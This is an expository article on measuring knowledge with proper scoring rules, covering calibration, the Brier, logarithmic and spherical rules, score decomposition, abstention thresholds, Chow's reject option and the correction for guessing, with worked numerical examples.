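# Measuring What an Agent Knows with Proper Scoring Rules and the Option to Abstain

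## What it takes to measure what an agent knows

A proper scoring rule is a formula for marking answers that gives a respondent the best average score when it reports exactly how sure it is. Examiners use these rules, often with the option to reply "I don't know", to measure what an agent knows, whether the agent is a student, a weather forecaster, a laboratory animal or a language model. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) reports that Masanao Toda in Japan, R. F. van Naerssen and Bruno de Finetti in Europe, and T. B. Roby in the United States each independently developed a procedure of this kind for school and personnel tests in the early 1960s.

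In all these procedures, an examiner asks a question and knows the true answer, which the agent may not know. The agent gives a report, which can be a ticked box, a word, a probability or a refusal to answer. A formula then turns the report and the true answer into a numerical score. The examiner cannot see the agent's state of mind, so the formula does not use it. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, remark that no biological law makes a student's responses reflect the student's probabilities. The examiner can only choose a formula that rewards truthful reports.

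### Why counting right answers is a poor measure

The usual exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. Suppose three students take one with twenty yes-or-no questions. Anna knows ten of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest. Ben vaguely remembers the material for every question and picks the right answer three times out of four. Carla feels certain of all twenty answers but gets five wrong. All three have an expected mark of 15, even though Anna still has ten answers to learn and Carla has five false beliefs to correct.

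Marking each answer only as correct or incorrect loses information about what the pupil knows. *What Pupils and Teachers Should Know About Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1967) lists the possibilities. A pupil who answers correctly may be completely informed, moderately informed, partially informed or not informed at all. A pupil who answers incorrectly may have no information, or partly or completely false information. A lucky guess earns the same point as firm knowledge, and neither an unlucky guess nor a confident mistake earns anything.

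They also distinguish three kinds of guessing. A pupil who finds all the options equally likely and picks one guesses blindly. A pupil who has ruled out some options and picks at random among the rest guesses partially blindly. A pupil who leans towards one option without being certain, and chooses it, makes what they call a rational guess. Blind guesses add luck to the mark, so the same pupil might score differently on another day. The problem with rational guesses is harder to notice, because a pupil who is 60% sure of the right answer always gets the same point as one who is certain of it, and repeating the test does not separate them.

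Telling pupils not to guess doesn't solve the problem either. A blank earns zero and a guess earns zero or one, so a pupil who wants a high mark should never leave a blank. Massengill and Shuford argued in their 1966 report that pupils also guess on open questions, where they have to supply the answer, because a pupil who can think of two possible answers in effect faces a multiple-choice question. Only a pupil who can think of no answer has to leave the space empty.

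### Credence and partial knowledge

The remedy starts by treating knowledge as a matter of degree. An agent's credence in a statement is the probability it assigns to the statement being true. Someone who is certain has a credence of 1 (or 0, if certain that the statement is false), and someone with no idea about a yes-or-no question has a credence of about one half. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, illustrate this with a vocabulary question that asks whether "puppy", "snail", "scratch", "grindstone" or "duck" is closest in meaning to "whelp". A student might put 60% on "puppy", 40% on "duck" and 0% on the rest. That student has ruled out three options and favors the correct one of the remaining two, but an ordinary exam would record only a correct answer.

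In *The Ability of Different Response and Scoring Methods*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1965) examined how well different ways of answering and marking a question distinguish degrees of partial knowledge. Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, quote the paper's central claim: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible." De Finetti saw little use in separating knowing from guessing. As Poizner and colleagues summarise his argument, the examiner's job is to find out the degree of knowledge from what examinees state about their own certainty. De Finetti also rejected the usual corrections for guessing, which assume that anyone without perfect knowledge picks at random, even though people with a partial or false memory do not.

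Partial knowledge is easy to demonstrate because an experimenter can create it. Poizner and colleagues gave 507 psychology students a test on obscure topics, with fact sheets that held just enough information to rule out one, two, three or four of the five options. One question asked for the three unique features of a Kentucky rifle. A student whose sheet mentioned only the flint ignition could rule out the one option without it, while a student whose sheet mentioned only the rifled bore could rule out three. Students who reported probabilities, or just ranked the options, got more reliable scores than students who ticked one box, meaning that less of the difference between their scores came from luck.

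Researchers took longer to settle whether detecting partial knowledge is feasible outside such a controlled setting. Examiners have devised many methods over five decades, according to *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*. In *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, Leclercq, Jans and colleagues (2000) report that half of the early studies found the new scores more valid (closer to what the test was meant to measure) but less reliable, while the other half found the reverse. They blame this conflict on the experiments, many of which asked students whether they were "fairly sure" or "strongly sure", phrases that no one can check against how often the students were right. Many also used scoring tables based on rules of thumb, some of which rewarded students for misstating their confidence.

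One might think that a single number for the agent's uncertainty would be enough. Information theory offers one, the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the agent's credences in the k possible answers. With three options H is largest, about 1.58 bits, when each has a credence of one third, and it is zero when the agent is certain of one of them. Shuford and Brown point out what is wrong with it as a measure of knowledge: it is zero for certainty in a false answer too. Carla, with her five confident mistakes, would come out as fully informed. So the quantity to look at is the credence the agent gives to the *true* answer, which only someone with the answer key can pick out.

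### Calibration

A single credence is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the right forecast. With many reports, we can check whether the agent is well calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise at every other level. Leclercq and Poumay compare agreement that holds only on average to a man who claims to be on time on average because he always arrives half an hour early or half an hour late.

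Leclercq and Poumay also report a study in which about 3,900 students entering universities in French-speaking Belgium answered 45 vocabulary questions and gave each answer one of six degrees of certainty, from 0% to 100%. The scale is coarse because earlier work had found that untrained adults can hardly tell apart more than about seven degrees. Overall, 49% of the answers were right, 46% were wrong and 5% were missing. But only 13% of all answers were both right and fully certain, and 4% were wrong and fully certain. Answers that were right and given with a certainty above 50%, which Leclercq and Poumay call usable knowledge, made up 33% of the total. Wrong answers given with a certainty above 50%, which they call dangerous, made up 20%.

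One can use the same published shares to calculate how often the students were right at each level, but only approximately, because the shares are rounded to whole percentages.

| Stated certainty | Answers that were right |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 76% |

The students' certainties are informative, because the share of correct answers in the right-hand column rises with certainty. But they are badly calibrated at both ends. About a quarter of the answers the students called certain were wrong, and a third of the answers they gave no chance were right, although a blind guess among the seven options would be right only one time in seven. Either the students knew more than they realized, or they could easily rule out some of the wrong options, which is also a modest form of partial knowledge.

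An agent can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the outcomes it predicts. If it gives a 50% chance of heads for every toss in a long series of fair coin tosses, it is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how any particular toss will land. A good measure therefore has to reward being confident and right as well as being honest about doubt, and some scoring rules do both.

Leclercq and colleagues describe an experiment that compares students' stated credences with what they did next. Fifty graduate students took a 15-question test and could then reread pages of the course before a second attempt. They reread the relevant page for 26% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain, 48% of those marked as 80% certain, and between 52% and 63% of those at the lower levels, in no clear order. The paper concludes that the more students doubt, the more they check. I think the results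 show only that students checked less often when they were fully certain, and about equally often at any level of serious doubt.

### Abstention and the three-way answer

Stating probabilities is laborious, and many agents cannot do it. A simpler report lets the agent give an abstention, which is a reply such as "I don't know" that gives no answer. A three-way answer is a reply of yes, no or "I don't know". For open questions, which can't be answered yes or no, the corresponding grades are right, wrong and withheld.

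A three-way answer of yes, no or abstain roughly measures an agent's credence in a statement. The agent answers yes if its credence is high, answers no if it is low, and abstains if it is in between. The limits of that middle range depend on the scoring. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a sensible agent always guesses; if it scores lower, the agent does better to abstain below some level of confidence. Under scoring that penalizes errors, Carla's confident mistakes still count as errors, while Anna can leave ten questions blank instead of tossing her coin.

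Three questions will serve as test cases from here on.

- Is 7 prime?
- Is 8,051 prime?
- What is this stranger's birthday?

Most readers can correctly answer "Is 7 prime?" with little or no further reasoning, so the answer is a known fact for them.

A derivable fact is one that follows from what an agent knows, whether or not the agent has worked it out. For example, hardly anyone has memorized whether 8,051 is prime, but anyone who can multiply can work it out. The number is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 14, so 2, 5 and 3 do not divide it. Roughly four in ten numbers of about that size that pass these checks are prime, so a reader who stops there should have a credence of about 40% that 8,051 is prime, and might well say "I don't know". Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) turns up a factor at the twenty-third attempt. A quicker way is to notice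 that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, so it is not prime.

The reader can guess the stranger's birthday by giving each day of the year a credence of about 1 in 365, but no amount of thought will improve on that.

An honest "I don't know" is the same answer whether the question is about 8,051 or the stranger's birthday. Asking for probabilities does not help much. If the birthday question becomes "Does this stranger's birthday fall in the first half of the year?", the reader's credence is about 50%, not far from the 40% for 8,051. The examiner can't tell from either report that the reader could settle the question about 8,051 with a pencil and a few minutes. The textbook theory of credence also misses this difference, since it commonly treats the agent as already knowing every logical consequence of what it knows.

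### What the method assumes

The scoring needs a settled true answer, so Shuford and Brown define a test item as having exactly one correct option. Even then, an agent may be unsure about something other than the subject. Shuford and Brown note that students can be unsure because they don't share the question-writer's standards or don't understand all of the wording. A student who knows all about prime numbers but has never met the English word "prime" will report a middling credence that 7 is prime, and the resulting score will wrongly indicate ignorance of arithmetic.

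The agent also has to understand how the scoring works. Poizner and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test their instructions, which filled four pages and explained why honest reports score best on average. The 32 psychology students who read them averaged 7.59 out of 8 on a comprehension check. This result does not carry over to young children or animals, who have to learn the scoring from its consequences.

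Finally, the agent has to try to maximise its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by its own credences. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) describes scoring systems under which a student maximises expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. A student with a different goal may have reason to misreport. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted by Shuford and Brown, gave the example of students competing for a single prize. Such a student wants the best chance of coming first, and may improve that chance by overstating every opinion and hoping for luck. A pass mark can have a similar effect on a student just below it.

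Students do exploit such loopholes. Leclercq and Poumay used finely graded bonuses for confidence for some years and found that their students adopted strategies such as declaring 60% certainty on every question, because that seemed to earn the most points for the least risk. Such reports reflect the scoring table and don't measure a student's confidence in any particular answer. Leclercq and Poumay went back to a cruder scheme, in which a student either earns a bonus point or does not.

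## Scoring a stated probability

Weather forecasters encountered exploitable scoring tables before examiners did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Choosing a forecast for its score was usually called "hedging". Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by a formula that nobody could exploit by misreporting them.

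### Why Brier's formula rewards honesty

Take a statement that is either true or false. Let p be the agent's credence in it and r the probability the agent reports. A scoring rule then consists of two functions: S(r, 1), the points for reporting r when the statement is true, and S(r, 0), the points when it is false. Before the agent learns the answer, its expected score is

p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0).

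The rule is proper if, for every credence p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives everyone one point whatever they report is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless because it gives an agent no reason to report p.

Brier's rule, also known as the quadratic rule, subtracts the squared error. Write y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, and let the agent earn 1 − (r − y)² points. An agent that is certain and right earns 1, one that is certain and wrong earns 0, and a report of 50% earns 0.75 either way. The expected penalty is

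p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is uniquely best. The second term is the expected loss due to the agent's uncertainty, and the agent can lower it only by learning more.

Many writers call the penalty itself the "Brier score", so lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both conventions appear in the literature. Brier also added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the scale to 0–2. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts in Brier's 1950 paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

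### The linear rule and two better ones

A simpler idea is to give the agent a score equal to the probability it gave to the right answer, which is r points if the statement is true and 1 − r if it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.7 then expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r points. This increases with r, so the agent does best by claiming certainty (r = 1), which scores 0.70 on average, against 0.58 for honestly reporting 0.7.

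Shuford and Brown explain the same failure for a student who may spread 100 points over the options of a question and keeps those on the correct one. Each point has the best chance of being kept on the option the student thinks most likely, so the student puts all 100 there, and the teacher learns only which option that is. Bickel (2009), in *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that students who are 51% and 85% sure of the same answer would hand in identical reports, while students who are 51% and 49% sure would hand in opposite ones.

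Two other rules are strictly proper, like Brier's. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. It gives ln r points if the statement is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false, so a perfect report earns 0 and any other report earns a negative score. The spherical rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to the psychologist T. B. Roby in 1964, divides the linear score by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The divisor is 1 for a report of certainty and about 0.71 for a report of 50%, which removes the advantage of exaggerating. An agent with a credence of 0.7 has the following expected scores.

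| Report | Linear | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.707 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.749 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.752 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.729 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | −∞ |

### One construction for all proper rules

In 1956 John McCarthy imagined paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, as McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter. McCarthy found the general form of the payment rules under which the weatherman expects to earn the most by stating the probabilities he believes. Leonard Savage developed this form in 1971, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) made it rigorous and extended it to outcomes of any kind.

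For a true-or-false statement the construction needs only a drawing. Put credence on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and draw any strictly convex curve G above it, meaning one that bends upwards everywhere. The agent's report r selects the tangent to the curve at r. If the statement turns out true, the agent earns the height of that tangent at the right edge, and if false, its height at the left edge:

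S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an expected score of G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve except where it touches, so the agent maximizes its expected score by reporting r = p, which gives G(p). Conversely, under any strictly proper rule, the expected score for each report is a straight line as a function of the agent's credence, and the maximum of these lines at each credence forms a convex curve.

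For the Brier rule, the curve is the parabola 1 − p(1 − p). For the logarithmic rule it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is minus the entropy of the agent's credences, and for the spherical rule it is √(p² + (1 − p)²). For the ordinary exam, with one point for picking the right answer, the curve is a V. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all credences above 50% lie on the same straight line and a student gains nothing by distinguishing 51% from 99%.

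The choice of curve determines how much expected score an agent loses by misreporting its probability. For a small misreport, the expected loss is about half the curvature, G″, times the square of the error. The Brier curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logarithmic curve has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. An agent that is 50% sure and reports 51% loses about 0.0001 points under the Brier rule and 0.0002 under the logarithmic rule. An agent that is 99% sure and reports 99.99% exaggerates by about the same amount and also loses about 0.0001 under the Brier rule, but it loses 0.036 under the logarithmic rule.

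The logarithmic rule also has no limit on how many points an agent can lose. An agent that assigns 0% to the true answer loses infinitely many points, whereas the Brier and spherical rules are bounded. Bickel considers the infinite penalty a merit, because a student who assigns 0% to an option claims that no slip or misreading could make it correct, and few students can honestly claim that. But a single typing error can ruin an otherwise excellent record. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

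### Questions with more than two options

When a question has k options, the agent reports a probability for each, r₁ to rₖ. If option i is correct, the logarithmic score is ln rᵢ, the spherical score is rᵢ/√(r₁² + … + rₖ²), and the Brier score can be written as 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₖ²). The spherical and Brier scores also depend on how the agent spread the rest of its probability over the wrong options.

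*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows the effect this can have, using an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. The Brier scores here are minus half the sum of the squared errors.

| Win / draw / loss for Brazil | Brier | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% / 45% / 0% | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | −0.25 | −0.69 |

The first forecaster gave the actual result the highest probability but scores worse than the second under the Brier rule. The third forecaster correctly ruled out a defeat but scores worst, because the Brier rule penalizes 50% on a draw more than 30% on a draw and 20% on a defeat.

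In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that with more than two options the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule that looks at nothing but the probability given to the correct answer. The reason takes a few lines. Suppose the score is some smooth function s(rᵢ). At the agent's best report, moving a sliver of probability from one option to another must gain nothing, so pᵢs′(rᵢ) has to be the same for every option. Propriety requires this to hold at the honest report, so

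p₁s′(p₁) = p₂s′(p₂) = p₃s′(p₃).

With three options, we can keep p₁ fixed and vary p₂, since p₃ can adjust to keep the total at 1. The quantity p s′(p) must then be the same at every p, so s(p) must be A ln p + B, with A positive. With two options, fixing p₁ also fixes p₂, and many other functions give proper scoring rules.

Whether a score should ignore the probabilities given to wrong options is debatable. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician José Bernardo thought only the probability near the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses. Such credit makes sense for temperatures, but the options of an exam question usually have no order. Bickel objects that students will find it unfair if someone who gave the right answer less probability gets the higher mark, and this objection seems strong for exam questions.

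Shuford and his colleagues called their method admissible probability measurement. The current term, "proper", seems to come from a 1968 paper by the statistician Robert Winkler and the meteorologist Allan Murphy. By 1974 Shuford and Brown were running the method on computers at the RAND Corporation, with funding from the US defense research agency. A student facing three options picked a point inside a triangle whose corners stood for the three answers, and the computer gave 50 log₁₀(k rᵢ) points, where k is the number of options. Spreading the probability evenly earned 0. The program allowed no report below 1%, to avoid infinite penalties, which made it somewhat less accurate for very small credences.

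On a question with two options, a student who claimed certainty gained 15 points if right and lost 85 if wrong, so one who was only guessing would lose 35 points on average. The rule also gave little credit for half-learned material. A student who is 75% sure of every answer is halfway between ignorance and mastery, and would get half of the possible gain over guessing on an ordinary exam, but only about 19% of it under the logarithmic rule.

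Savage hoped that tests like these would teach people, perhaps from early childhood, to judge the strength of their own opinions. They never replaced the ordinary exam, but Bickel describes graduate courses at Stanford, Illinois and Texas that use logarithmic scoring. Students in these courses choose whether to change their probabilities of zero to a small number such as 0.001, which limits their loss if an answer they ruled out is correct.

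### Ten reports under two rules

Suppose an agent gives probabilities for ten statements, five of which are true. The table shows the total Brier penalty (r − y)² and the total logarithmic score at each stated probability.

| Stated probability | Statements | True | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 0.84 | −2.62 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.76 | −2.28 |
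| All | 10 | 5 | 2.10 | −6.28 |

The averages are 0.21 and −0.63. An agent that answered 50% every time would get 0.25 and −0.69, so this agent did somewhat better by both rules.

Suppose the agent had reported 99% instead of 90%. Its average Brier penalty would rise only to 0.22, which still beats the constant 50%, but its average logarithmic score would drop to −0.83, which is clearly worse than the constant 50%. Both rules are strictly proper, yet they rank the agent and the constant forecast in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many forecasts. The examiner therefore has to choose a rule based on how heavily to penalize confident errors.

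### Which part of the score reflects knowledge

The average Brier penalty mixes several things, and *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) separates them into three terms. Group the statements by the probability the agent stated. Let nₖ be the number of statements in group k, rₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share that were true, and let o be the share of true statements among all n. Then

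average penalty = (1/n) Σ nₖ(rₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term measures miscalibration, which meteorologists call reliability. The second, resolution, measures how much the share of true statements varies across the agent's groups. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

In the example with ten statements, those given a probability of 90% were true 75% of the time, and those given 20% were true 25% of the time. The miscalibration term is 0.01, resolution is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21. The logarithmic penalty splits the same way, into 0.040 − 0.105 + 0.693 = 0.628.

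Resolution is the part that reflects knowledge of the subject. An agent that says 50% for every toss of a fair coin has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its penalty is just the uncertainty of 0.25. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that being better informed improves the resolution term under any proper rule. Statistical correction can fix miscalibration after the fact but cannot add resolution, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain. Reading the agent's "90%" as 75% and its "20%" as 25% would lower the average penalty to 0.20, and no relabelling of the groups could lower it further. In a larger worked example by Kolassa, with 64 forecasts, miscalibration accounts for only 0.012 of the Brier score of 0.199.

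Resolution measures the information that an examiner could extract from an agent's reports, which equals what the agent knows only if the agent is also reasonably well calibrated. An agent that gives 0% to every true statement and 100% to every false one has perfect resolution, because its reports separate the two kinds completely. Its beliefs are all false, but this failure appears entirely as miscalibration. Small samples also inflate resolution. If an agent states a different probability for each of ten statements, every group contains one statement, so oₖ is always 0 or 1 and resolution is perfect whatever the agent knows.

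Comparing scores from different tests can mislead because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing agents on the same questions. Forecasters often try to get around this by expressing a score as an improvement over a reference forecast, such as always stating the base rate. These "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the reward for hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

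### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

All of this assumes that the agent wants the highest expected score. If the points are worth money, or a grade, the agent may value the first points more than the last. Let u be the value it puts on a score and u′ the value of a little more. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the agent's best report then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(r, 1))/u′(S(r, 0)).

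The last factor is 1 for an agent that values all points equally. For a risk-averse agent, an extra point is worth more when the score is low, so an agent that leans towards "true" has a factor below 1 and understates its confidence. For example, if the agent values a Brier score at its square root, it reports about 65% when its credence is 70%, and an examiner who trusted that report would underestimate what the agent knows. Bickel found that risk aversion distorts reports least under the logarithmic rule, even though that rule's penalties are unlimited.

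Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, show that an examiner who knows an upper limit on the agent's risk aversion can turn any proper rule into one that keeps the misreports as small as the examiner likes. A more common remedy needs no such knowledge. The examiner pays in chances of winning a fixed prize:

1. The agent reports r, and the examiner computes a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − y)².
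2. The examiner draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The agent wins the prize if the number is below the score, and otherwise gets nothing.

The agent now either wins or loses, so its expected value rises linearly with its chance of winning. An agent with a credence of 0.7 has a 79% chance of the prize if it reports honestly and a 70% chance if it claims certainty. It prefers the 79% chance however risk-averse it is. The method needs a bounded score, so it works with the Brier and spherical rules, but with the logarithmic rule only if there is a cut-off. It also assumes that the agent treats chances arising from its own doubt like those arising from the random draw, and that it has no other stake in whether the statement is true. How real people respond to such payments has to be tested empirically.

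Lottery chances do not help when an agent has no single credence. Suppose it considers any probability between 60% and 80% reasonable, and judges each report by its worst expected score across that range. Chambers and colleagues cite Grünwald and Dawid's result that such an agent reports the probability in its range at which G is lowest. Under the Brier rule, the agent reports 60% for this range and 50% for a range from 40% to 80%. The examiner cannot tell whether the agent has such a range or a single credence equal to its report.

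### The weak incentive to be exact

Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report has the best expected score, but often only by a little. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) point out in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* that the expected loss under the Brier rule is the squared distance between the report and the true probability, so more accurate forecasters score better on average. Squaring also makes the penalty for small errors tiny. An agent with a credence of 70% that reports 75% loses an expected 0.0025 points. Over 100 independent questions, that adds up to a quarter of a point out of 100, while luck would typically move the agent's total by nearly two points. The agent therefore has little reason to distinguish 70% from 75% if doing so takes effort.

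Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change this comparison, because the variation due to luck grows by the same factor. If the scores are paid in money, it also makes risk aversion matter more. The examiner can choose a different curve, but the slope of G at r is S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), so if all scores must lie between 0 and 1, the slope can rise by at most 2 between r = 0 and r = 1. The Brier rule spreads that rise evenly over all credences. An examiner who wants a stronger incentive around 90% has to accept a weaker one elsewhere. In the extreme case, the whole rise occurs at a single point, where G has a kink, and the agent only has to decide whether its credence is above or below that point.

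## Scoring an answer that may be withheld

An exam that deducts points for wrong answers but not for blanks is a scoring rule with a single kink. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If p is the agent's credence that its best answer is right, answering has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

This is positive when p exceeds the confidence threshold

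t = L/(1 + L).

The agent does better to abstain when its confidence is below t, and at exactly t the choice makes no difference. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), the odds of being right at the threshold. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at even odds (t = 0.5), a penalty of 3 at three to one (t = 0.75), and a penalty of 9 at nine to one (t = 0.9). With no penalty, as on the ordinary exam, the threshold is 0.

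### Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining

The examiner can create the same incentive without deducting points, by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. Answering then has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the agent should again answer when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this rule into the one that penalizes errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this conversion in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and they want tests for language models to state such rules openly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a third version, which subtracts t without dividing and has the simplest expected score for answering, p − t.

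| Scale | Right | Withheld | Wrong | With t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −L | 1, 0, −3 |
| Abstention reward | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Difference from abstaining | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |

On the third scale, an agent's average score on a test is its coverage (the share of questions it answers) times the amount by which its accuracy on those questions exceeds t. It therefore beats the always-abstain baseline only if that accuracy is above t. An agent can do this without following the threshold on each question. With t = 0.75, an agent that is right on 95% of one half of its answers and 65% of the other half has an overall accuracy of 80%, so it beats the baseline, but it would have scored higher by withholding the second half.

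The three scales rank agents identically at any one threshold, but their rankings can differ when an examiner adds up results from several thresholds. On the penalty scale, a wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses nine times as many points as one at t = 0.5, but on the third scale it loses only 1.8 times as many. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports both penalties and rewards because, on the reward scale, the most an agent can gain over abstaining shrinks as t rises.

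In 1966, Massengill and Shuford put several exam formats into one such family, in which a student earns q points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ordinary exam has q = 0. They used the name "admissible choice" only for schemes with q above one half, under which a sensible student answers only when the chosen option seems more likely to be right than wrong.

### Chow's reject option

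Engineers faced the same decision when they built machines to read printed characters, since a machine can reject a character it cannot identify instead of guessing. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting and how it trades errors against rejections. In the version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes to Chow, a rejection has a fixed penalty c, and the machine should reject whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds c. If the penalty for an error is 1, the machine should reject whenever the probability of error exceeds c.

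In exam points, an abstention scores 1 less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L less, so abstaining loses 1/(1 + L) as much as an error does. This ratio is Chow's c, and it equals 1 − t. A reject cost of c = 0.25 therefore gives the same rule as an error penalty of L = 3.

In Chow's tradeoff, if the examiner lowers t slightly, the agent answers a few more questions, each with a chance of about 1 − t of being wrong. Errors therefore rise by about 1 − t for each question the agent no longer withholds. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) expresses this as the slope of a plot of errors against rejections, whose steepness at any point equals the rejection threshold.

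As an example, take a well-calibrated agent whose credences in its best answers are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Threshold t | Withheld | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 43.75% | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 removes 18.75 errors per hundred questions and loses 31.25 right answers. Raising it again to 0.9 removes only 5.25 more errors and loses another 24.75 right answers. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad an error is for the people who rely on the answers, which is an input to the theory.

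The relation also lets one calculate the error rate from the abstention rates, without an answer key, by adding up the small changes from one threshold to the next. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell applied this in a 1972 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. They used unlabelled samples to check whether a recognition system had the right model of its data. When the system had to estimate its probabilities from limited data, the method underestimated the actual errors. An overconfident student would cause the same problem, because abstentions depend on how likely the student thinks an error is. I would therefore still use an answer key.

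### The correction for guessing

School examiners used a much milder penalty long before Chow. Early critics of multiple-choice tests objected that pupils could gain points by luck. The remedy, as Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, started from the assumption that a pupil either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. With four options, about one random pick in four succeeds, so every three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer, and the examiner takes that point back. For k options, R right answers and W wrong ones, the corrected score is

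R − W/(k − 1).

For questions with k options, the error penalty is L = 1/(k − 1), so the threshold is t = 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess. A pupil who guesses blindly on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0, the same as for a blank sheet.

Any partial knowledge makes answering pay. A pupil who can rule out j of the k options and picks at random among the rest expects

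j/((k − 1)(k − j))

points per question. With five options, this comes to 1/16 of a point for ruling out one, 1/6 for two and 3/8 for three. Frary's example is a pupil who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 questions. Guessing gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

For years, instructions nevertheless told pupils not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that pupils who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able pupils who followed it. According to Frary, almost all later instructions tell pupils to guess whenever they can rule out an option, and to leave a question blank only if every option looks equally good. Frary also mentions a variant that adds points for blanks instead of deducting them for errors, which is again the abstention reward, with 1/k of a point per blank.

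If nobody leaves a blank, the correction doesn't change how test-takers rank. With N questions, W is N − R, so the corrected score is (kR − N)/(k − 1), which increases linearly with the number of right answers.

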